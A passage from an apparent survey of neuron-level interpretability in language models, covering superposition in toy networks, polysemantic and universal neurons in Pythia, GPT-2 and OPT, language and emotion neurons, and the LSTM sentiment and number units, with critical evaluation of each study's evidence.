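Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is present, so the cost is proportional to $p$. Sharing causes an error only when both are present and partly cancel out, so its cost is proportional to $p^2$. Sharing is therefore the best choice when

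$$p < \frac{2\min(1, I)}{1+I}.$$

If the features are equally important, they share the dimension for any $p$ below 1. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, they share it when $p$ is below about 18%, and above that the first feature has it to itself. If the second is ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but above it the second feature has the dimension to itself. In general, a feature is most likely to have its own dimension if it is common and much more important than the others competing for it, while rare features share.

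In the networks Elhage and colleagues trained, the best arrangement of features changed abruptly at certain values of sparsity and importance, a shift they compare to a phase change in physics. When features were common, a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Without ReLU, the same network never used superposition, because negative overlaps between features then cause errors too.

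The trained networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together and opposite directions to features that never occurred together.

### From the toy network to an MLP layer

The pentagon network differs from an MLP layer in two ways. Its hidden layer is linear, so its axes are as arbitrary as a residual stream's coordinates are in theory. It also only stores the features it is given, while an MLP layer computes new ones. Gurnee and colleagues call superposition in the first case representational and in the second computational. They consider computational superposition much less well understood, because the nonlinearities add interference that the dot product between two directions doesn't capture.

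Elhage and colleagues built two further networks that come closer. One has a ReLU on its hidden layer, which has five neurons for ten features of decreasing importance. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. At frequencies between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. At 4% or below, every feature used a pair of neurons, and no neuron represented only one feature. The weakness of this network is that the hidden ReLU only makes its task harder.

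The other network has to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, a task that does require ReLU. With 100 features and 40 neurons, it showed the same shift as features became rarer. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features stayed monosemantic. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for one or more others, so their strongest activations would again make them look more monosemantic than they were.

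These results make it plausible that a real MLP layer contains both kinds of neuron. Elhage and colleagues expect to find both in real networks, but are far less confident that the pentagons and other geometric patterns will appear there. Nobody can directly check how well the results carry over, because we don't have a list of a real model's true features.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

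A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A layer with exactly as many features as neurons has room to give each feature its own neuron, but it could still represent the features along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features.

Chance is another possible cause. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemanticity can arise even when a network doesn't need to share neurons between features. This could happen because a network's weights start at random values, so some neurons initially respond a little to two unrelated features. Training then strengthens whatever already reduces the error. If the two features rarely occur together, there may be little pressure to separate them, even if another neuron is free.

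Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that a network can have several equally good solutions with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. They randomly compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. They called a neuron monosemantic if more than 0.999 of its total response went to the feature it responded to most. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error, but those with higher rates had far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. Starting the neurons with negative biases produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate.

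So the solution a network reaches can depend on incidental details of training. But these networks had twice as many neurons as features, and a language model almost certainly doesn't. The solutions also weren't always equally good. When the networks had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic ones had lower error. Even the most monosemantic networks had around 64 neurons that fired for many features and adjusted the output as a whole.

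If polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, removing it from a model of a given size should make the model worse. If it comes from chance or from the choice among equally good solutions, a change to training might remove it without making the model worse. Different explanations could apply to different neurons in the same model.

### Word pairs in early layers

The clearest evidence of superposition in a language model comes from phrases. "Social security" is two tokens, and together they mean something that neither means alone, so some early layer has to combine them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs. Superposition causes few errors here because only one pair can end at any given position, so two pair features are never present at the same token. A pair is also either present or absent, which avoids the problem of weak features disappearing.

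Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for neurons in Pythia models that detect each of 21 such compounds. For each compound, the negative examples were word pairs that shared one of its words. Many single neurons separated their compound from the negative examples almost perfectly. On ordinary text, however, each of these neurons, including the "prime factors" neuron described earlier, fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

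The model can still identify a phrase by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire when only one of the words was present. Each also fired on other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security", 3 on one other phrase that differs for each neuron, and 0 on everything else. No threshold on a single neuron can isolate "social security", but the three activations sum to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each of the other phrases.

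Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best neurons in a layer predicted the compounds better than the 50 best directions in a random basis. This is evidence against the possibility that the features are just arbitrarily rotated relative to the neurons, with no shortage of neurons involved. They argue for a shortage but don't measure it. For example, GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons, which number roughly five million. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't rule out that some of the sharing they saw arose by chance.

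The weights provide some further evidence of superposition. In the circle arrangement, packing in more features brings neighbours closer together, so the vectors must be longer and the bias more negative. The two equations above give a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 for five features, and 5.2 and −4.2 for ten. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input vector by its bias and found that the product was notably more negative in the first quarter of the MLP layers, as expected under heavy superposition.

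### Context neurons in middle layers

A feature like "this text is in French" is much less suited to sharing a neuron. It stays on for long stretches and occurs together with many other features, so it would constantly interfere with any feature that shared its neuron. The model also has to build it up from many small clues, so it is more a matter of degree than a word pair is. It also affects the prediction of nearly every token. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that such features might be worth a whole neuron, and searched for neurons specific to a natural language, a programming language or a source of documents.

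Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons responding to a specific context were mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model fires on the keyword "return" in Go programs but not in other programming languages. Other neurons responded to documents from the US Patent Office. The researchers suggest that one function of such neurons is to distinguish identical tokens that work differently in different contexts.

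Models depend on these neurons to very different degrees. Zeroing one French neuron, as mentioned earlier, raised error by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. That effect is 40 times smaller, in a model with about 44 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is consistent with the larger model spreading the same job over more neurons.

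Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, but this is hard to prove for two reasons. First, the feature is hard to define, because the neurons don't follow the obvious categories. Many of the code neurons, for example, don't fire inside comments, so "code" is not quite the right description. Second, rare triggers are easy to miss. Suppose the French neuron also responds to an unrelated phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens. A random sample of 300 million tokens has only a 26% chance of containing the phrase, and even if it does, one token will have almost no effect on any average.

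The theory makes this worse because it predicts such exceptions. Sharing a neuron does the least harm to an important feature when the other feature is rare and never occurs alongside it. A French neuron could therefore also respond to something found only in, say, a certain kind of computer code, where nobody studying French would look. Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking the strongest activations within types of text that should contain no French.

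On average, features became concentrated in fewer neurons as the Pythia models grew. This happened with features related to programming languages and facts about people, while those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some features may instead split into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. Detecting capitals in general would then take several neurons, each more specific than the original.

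### Neurons that recur across training runs

Case studies like these don't show how common neurons with a clear meaning are. One way to estimate this without interpreting each neuron is to train the same model several times from different random starting weights. A neuron that arises by accident should differ from run to run, while one that represents something useful might reappear.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five versions each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They recorded every MLP neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one version, found the best-correlated neuron in each of the others. Some correlation would appear even if the axes meant nothing, so they subtracted the best correlation with a set of random mixtures of neurons. For neuron $i$ and a set $M$ of other versions, the excess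 correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium qualified. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and rose to 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

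Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. The most common type responded to one word or part of a word. Eighteen letters of the alphabet had a neuron that fired most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to medical text, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Most universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that responds to one thing. The activations of typical non-universal neurons followed a bell curve.

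Some universal neurons are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Many neurons in the last few layers each lower the scores of a group of tokens, yet tend to fire when the next token does come from that group. Another neuron, in the final layer, makes the model's prediction less confident while hardly changing which tokens score highest. It adds a long vector that has almost no direct effect on the next-token scores, but the model then rescales the whole residual vector to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it. Such a neuron may not represent any feature of the text.

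The 1 to 5% figure counts universal neurons, which are not necessarily monosemantic. A neuron could respond to only one feature in one version of the model and have no counterpart in another, and a universal neuron could also respond to rare features that barely affect its correlation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such rare features may explain why many universal neurons have near-duplicates within the same model, since the duplicates may share the common feature but differ on the rare ones. They also acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold.

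The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 Small through training and found that the share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. With a threshold of 0.4 the final share was 11.33%, and with 0.6 it was 2.41%. Universality was fairly stable during training, as more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next.

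Nandan and colleagues' ablation result is harder to interpret. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means about 94% of the neurons could be removed without much harm. They don't explain why, and a result this surprising needs replication. The two groups also differ in more than universality, since the 2024 study found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights. Removing one therefore takes more out of the residual stream than removing a typical neuron does.

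### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) counted particular kinds of neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is exactly zero when it is inactive, and researchers don't have to choose a threshold for counting it as active.

Many neurons never became active. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% stayed at zero on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. All the layers with many such "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more dead neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are in short supply. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mainly with simple patterns such as words, which are few enough for some to have dedicated neurons. They add that the dead neurons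 may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the text. Another possibility is that the neurons stopped firing during training and could not recover, since a ReLU neuron that never fires receives no signal to change its weights.

Many of the live neurons in those layers detect particular tokens. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to meet three conditions:

- Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
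- It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears.
- The tokens that pass the second condition still account for at least 95% of its activations between them.

These conditions set requirements for both precision and recall in ordinary text, which makes this one of the stricter tests in the literature. In the 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 neurons passed. Most responded to variants of one word, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. Different layers covered mostly different tokens, and together they covered more than 10,000. Over 80% of these neurons wrote a vector pointing away from the token they detected, which suggests that they help remove the current word from the residual stream to make room for the next one. Neurons that detected two- and three-token sequences followed a similar pattern and were much more common in the larger models.

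This can be reconciled with the evidence from Pythia, where early neurons were the most polysemantic, because the two studies looked at different models and mostly at different features. A large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to many of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, but too few to do the same for billions of token pairs. An early layer could easily contain dedicated neurons for some words and use superposition for most phrases.

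A third group of neurons responds to a token's position, regardless of the words. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much information a token's position, from 1 to 2,048, gives about whether a neuron is active. Some neurons fire only within certain ranges of positions, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. Larger models have fewer neurons with such sharp boundaries. Positional neurons don't fit the view that an MLP layer is a lookup table keyed by patterns in the text.

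### Language-specific neurons in current models

Work on multilingual models has moved from single neurons to large sets. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the usual method, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, records how often each neuron's activation is positive in each language. It labels a neuron language-specific when these frequencies have low entropy, as they do when the activation is often positive in one language and rarely in the others.

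In gated models this misses neurons whose activations for one language stand out while remaining negative, or remain positive throughout but differ in size. The 2026 paper compares the full distributions instead. If $p_k(v)$ is the distribution of a neuron's activation in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never coincide. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and keeps the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is small enough. The smaller group is then the neuron's language or languages.

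The paper applies this to seven languages in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. In Llama it identified 2,972 neurons specific to one language, about 425 per language on average. To test them, it replaced the activations of one language's neurons with their average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language as ablating the neurons the older method picked. The improvement was largest for English. Ablating the neurons that two earlier methods assigned to English had no measurable effect on it, whereas ablating those from the new method raised the prediction error by 1.47.

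Chinese was an exception. Ablating the neurons linked only to Chinese did almost nothing, because 93% of the neurons that the method linked to Chinese were also linked to at least one other language. The largest group was for Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters. Ablating those 232 neurons raised the error by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

Whether a neuron looks specific to one language therefore depends on which languages are compared. If Japanese had not been among the seven, those 232 neurons might have looked specific to Chinese. Similarly, some of the Spanish neurons may also respond to Portuguese, which was not one of the seven. The experiment is strong evidence that the models use these sets of neurons, but somewhat weaker evidence that any one of them represents a single language.

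### Measuring polysemanticity

No existing measure reliably shows how polysemantic a whole model is. Yan and colleagues tried the product of input length and bias that had set the early layers of Pythia apart. By this measure, the two largest GPT-2 models appeared more monosemantic than the medium one, but GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, appeared less monosemantic than all three. The Pythia models showed no consistent order by size either. Yan and colleagues point out that models also differ in their training data and methods, so comparisons between them may not mean much. The measure can't be used on Llama models, because their neurons have no bias.

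*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes a different problem with measures based on activations, which typically count how many concepts activate a neuron regardless of whether the texts involved share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about money and in passages about rivers would count as polysemantic, because the two topics are unrelated. But it may simply detect the word "bank", which is ambiguous in English, and in that case it is as specific as any of the token detectors in OPT. The paper separates neurons that distinguish between the senses of a word from neurons that don't, and proposes a way to measure how much of a neuron's apparent polysemanticity comes from shared words.

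## Sentiment, quotation and bracket cells in early recurrent networks

The first well-known reports of readable units in language models came from LSTMs.

### Cells for quotations, line length and nesting

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character, some on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on Linux source code (6.2 million characters). They ran text through the best network for each dataset and coloured every character by the value stored in one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. They then looked through the coloured texts for recognisable patterns and published the clearest.

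One cell switched on inside quotations. Another cell's activation was high after a line break and fell with each character until the next line break. In the network trained on Linux source code, some cells switched on inside comments and strings or in the parentheses after an "if". Another became more active as the indentation deepened, which matches the nesting depth in tidy code.

The LSTM's update rule makes such cells plausible. A cell's stored value changes at each character according to

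$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the forget gate, $i_t$ the input gate and $g_t$ the new material. An opening quotation mark can write a value into the cell, but to preserve it through a long quotation, $f_t$ has to stay very close to 1 and $i_t$ near 0. With $f_t = 0.99$, only 10% of the value would remain after 230 characters, while 0.999 would preserve 79%. The quotation cell did track a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter quotations and then generalise. They also found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. A line-length cell needs only a small subtraction at each step: if it starts at 1 and loses 1/35 per character, it reaches −1 after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in their copy of the novel.

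The paper doesn't count the readable cells, but Karpathy informally estimated at the time that about 5% of cells were readable. The published examples are the most striking of these, so they are weak evidence about a typical cell.

The evidence for these cells supports only the first of the four claims, correlation, and it rests on a visual impression from short passages. Karpathy and colleagues didn't measure precision or recall, ablate a cell, or set one by hand. Other interpretations are possible. The quotation cell might respond partly to conversational wording, which one could check by deleting the opening quotation mark. The indentation cell might count tabs at the start of a line instead of unclosed braces, which one could check with badly indented code.

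They did show that the network as a whole uses long-range structure. It was better than a model limited to the last 20 characters at predicting line breaks and closing braces whose opening brace was more than 20 characters back. The network must therefore hold this information somewhere, but the comparison doesn't show that the displayed cells hold it.

Researchers have since found counterparts of these cells in transformers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model trained with most of its weights at zero, which makes its computations easier to trace. Coordinate 1249 of its residual stream encodes the nesting depth of a list. An attention head computes this value by averaging a signal for open brackets over the context, so it depends on the length of the context as well as the number of brackets. The researchers used this account to predict the model's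 behaviour on new inputs and to design an attack that also worked on ordinary dense models. These results are much stronger evidence than a passage of text coloured by a cell's activation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a circuit for closing strings, in which one MLP neuron fires on double quotation marks and another on single ones.

Sparse training encourages tidy units of this kind, so they may be rarer in ordinary models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. They found that the model tracks the number of characters with several features rather than a single countdown. As the number grows, the model's internal vector moves along a curve through several dimensions, and different features are active on different stretches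 of the curve.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a much more abstract unit. They used a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input has more influence on how the state changes. It had one layer of 4,096 units and read text byte by byte. They trained it only to predict the next byte, without sentiment labels, on 82 million Amazon product reviews (about 38 billion bytes). One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors.

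To find out what the network had learned, the researchers ran labelled reviews through it and recorded all 4,096 cell values at the end of each review, squashed to between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on these values to predict whether the review was positive. The classifier chose its weights $w_j$ to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. The researchers chose it because it worked better with few labelled examples, which suggested that only a few units mattered. When they inspected the weights, one unit stood out.

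On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of this unit's final values had two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained. OpenAI's announcement post, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), made the same claim.

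The figures don't support that conclusion. Let $Y$ be the sentiment of a review, $u$ the unit and $r$ all the other units, and let $I$ measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(Y; u, r) = I(Y; u) + I(Y; r \mid u).$$

The gap of 0.58 percentage points suggests that the other units add little once this unit's value is known. They could still be highly informative on their own, just as a second thermometer in a room adds almost nothing to the first but still gives the temperature. We can't tell from the classifier's weights either, because an L1 penalty tends to keep the best of several redundant inputs and drop the rest.

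The researchers also tested whether the unit affects what the network writes by generating reviews with the unit fixed at +1 or −1 at every step. The samples generated at +1 praised a hammock and a pair of trousers, while those generated at −1 complained of broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative samples also contained favourable sentences, which the researchers thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

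This is evidence that the unit can control sentiment. The two settings pushed the text in opposite directions, as predicted, and general damage to the network would not explain that. But the paper prints only a handful of samples and doesn't report how often each setting worked, or what happens when another unit is set to extreme values.

It is also unclear how broad the unit's feature is. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, a classifier using all the units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below a linear classifier that used only short word sequences. Radford and colleagues attribute this partly to concepts such as hospitality, which matter for businesses but not for products. They did not check what activates the sentiment unit in text other than reviews.

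They tentatively suggest two reasons why such a unit exists. Sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, and the gates act on each cell separately, which may encourage individual cells to represent individual features.

### What the other units held

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained a new copy of the network and again found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment, though with the opposite sign, so the unit was not an accident of a single training run. For most of their tests they used the original network and compared classifiers given all the units, all but the sentiment unit, or only the sentiment unit. They tested on IMDB and three sets of shorter texts: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and customer reviews. The table gives the percentage each classifier got right.

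| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. On all four datasets, the other 4,095 units together gave higher accuracy than the sentiment unit alone.

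Information about sentiment was also spread widely across the network. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that unit, so its presence doesn't explain the result. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets 100 units against one, and the single unit still did remarkably well. But the result shows that the rest of the network also carried a good deal of information about sentiment.

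In their re-analysis, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, but they left the unit active in the LSTM, where it could pass its information to other units as the network read each review. Their result therefore shows that the final state holds sentiment in many places, but not that the network could do without the unit. Testing that would require holding the unit at its average during reading and measuring how much worse the network's predictions became, which neither paper did.

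A second experiment suggests that the final state represents local sentiment rather than the sentiment of the whole text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy to 50.30%, about the same as calling every review positive. Averaging the units' values over the whole text made the classifier much more robust. These tests used all the units, so they don't isolate the sentiment unit, but they are consistent with the original description of it as a running estimate of local sentiment.

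The original paper came close to claiming exclusivity, the strongest kind of claim. Its evidence establishes a strong correlation between the unit and sentiment. It also gives good but informal support for the claim that the network uses the unit, since changing the unit changed the generated reviews. The unit's selectivity for sentiment is largely untested. The re-analysis refutes exclusivity but not the other claims, so the defensible conclusion is that the network has one unusually good sentiment unit among many that carry the same information.

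### Sentiment and emotion in transformers

Work on transformers has mostly looked for a sentiment direction in the residual stream instead of a single unit. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models. Their simplest method for finding a sentiment direction was to put positive and negative adjectives into a template sentence about a film, average the residual vectors at the adjectives in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Four other methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity was at least 0.73 between any two of the five directions and at most 0.02 between any of them and a random direction. Each direction drew on many residual coordinates, and no single coordinate corresponded to the LSTM's sentiment unit.

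To test whether a model uses such a direction, researchers remove it from the residual vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x} \rightarrow \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1. If $\mathbf{v}$ lies along one axis, this is the same as zeroing one coordinate, so ablating a residual unit is a special case. Tigges and colleagues applied this at every layer and token of Pythia-2.8B, on SST reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

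Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. The model apparently collects a clause's sentiment at the comma that follows it and later reads it from there. Sentiment is therefore spread across positions in the text as well as coordinates.

A few individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small do contribute to sentiment, with output vectors that point unusually strongly along the sentiment direction. One seems to fire on phrases such as "on the other hand" when they follow something negative, and several others involve negation. These descriptions come only from the examples that activate each neuron most. If they are right, the neurons respond to particular constructions and adjust a sentiment signal that many components share.

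Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the neurons behind six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They prompted the model to reply to everyday events in anger, sadness and so on, and computed a direction for each emotion in each layer. They then ranked the MLP neurons by their contribution to that direction,

$$a_j\,(\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}),$$

which is the neuron's activation times the extent to which its output vector points along $\mathbf{v}$. Zeroing the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply lowered the emotion score on new examples. Zeroing as many as 128 per layer lowered it little further, and random neurons had almost no effect.

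The result is less surprising than it looks, because the emotion score is the residual stream's position along the same directions, summed over the layers. The researchers removed the neurons that push hardest along a direction and found less movement along it. The levelling-off is more informative, because it suggests that a few neurons supply most of the MLP layers' contribution. However, even the smallest intervention silenced 56 neurons across the model's 28 layers. The ablation results also concern internal scores, not the emotion in the model's replies.

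Their test of sufficiency did use the replies. They changed the activations of selected neurons and attention heads without giving the model any instruction about emotion, and 99.65% of the replies expressed the intended emotion. This is strong evidence that the selected components can together produce emotional text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one neuron.

*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) credits Lee and colleagues (2025) with confirming that "emotion neurons" exist in Llama models, but Wang and colleagues point out that masking those neurons had inconsistent or trivial effects. Both can be true, since neurons can correlate with an emotion without being necessary for recognising it. Evidence from models that process speech is more specific. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman,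 2026) found that deactivating the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion in three such models. Recognition of the other emotions serves as a control for general damage, but the finding again concerns sets of neurons rather than single neurons.

Radwan (2026) ran more recent ablations in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaging a model's internal vectors over about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then taking the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this valence direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, lowered accuracy on SST by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average, though Radwan tried only three per model.

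However, Radwan measured this accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on the intact model's activations and not retrained after the ablation. Such a classifier can fail because it relied on the missing direction, even if the same information remains elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest did retrain theirs, and its accuracy barely changed. The two results are therefore compatible, and retraining might have recovered much of the loss in Qwen3-8B. Adding the direction also failed to steer the sentiment of text from Qwen and Gemma models, though it had a moderate effect in Llama and Mistral models. Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence that a model uses a sentiment direction, because they measured the model's own answers.

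None of these studies supports a single neuron over a direction, and none compares the best neuron with the best direction in the same model. Other recent work also starts from directions. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe Anthropic's finding of 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude, which influence its output. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the approach in two open models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for valence. Selectivity is a problem for directions too. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) notes that a model that merely recognises the word "rejected" could produce the same probing signal as one that represents valence, and uses a test that controls for topic. A single direction may also be insufficient to represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026)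 looks for differences that a shared sentiment direction leaves out by keeping the described event fixed while varying its sentiment and how the sentiment is used.

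## Number and syntax units in recurrent networks

Grammatical number allows a more exact test of a unit than sentiment does, because it has only two values and grammar determines when a network needs it. A network that has read "the boys near the car" should predict "greet", not "greets". The singular noun "car" makes this harder because it comes between the plural subject and its verb. Linguists call such a noun an attractor, because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. To avoid the mistake, a recurrent network has to store the number of "boys" unchanged while reading "near the car", then use it to predict the verb.

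Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a test for LSTMs. They trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict the number of the upcoming verb, and it was wrong only 0.83% of the time. On constructed sentences, one unit held the number of the main subject, another the number of the latest noun, and a third tracked whether the current word was inside an embedded clause. Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A very large Google network preferred the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

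Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got better results from word prediction after a careful search for training settings. Their LSTMs had two layers of 650 units and were trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. A network might get agreement right from meaning alone, for example by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. To rule this out, the researchers also replaced the content words in their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The English networks chose the right verb form in 81.0% of the real sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. Always choosing the more common form would have scored 65.9% and 42.5%.

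### Silencing 1,300 units in turn

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested the individual units of one of these English networks. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the tests with each of the 1,300 units fixed at zero, one at a time.

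Two units in the second layer stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where silencing the unit lowered accuracy by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
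| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Corpus sentences of mixed types | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Silencing unit 776 lowers accuracy only when the subject is plural, and silencing unit 988 lowers it only when the subject is singular. If silencing unit 776 had damaged the network in general, accuracy would have fallen on sentences with singular subjects too. The 44-point drop is also too large to have arisen by chance from testing 1,300 units, because the sampling error with 600 sentences is one or two percentage points.

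Silencing unit 988, the singular unit, severely impaired the network on the constructed sentences but had no comparable effect on the corpus sentences. A researcher who had tested only natural text would have found only the plural unit.

### How a unit carries number to the verb

The evidence goes beyond ablation because the LSTM's equations show how a unit could do this job. At each word, a layer receives an input $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$, and computes

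$$
\begin{aligned}
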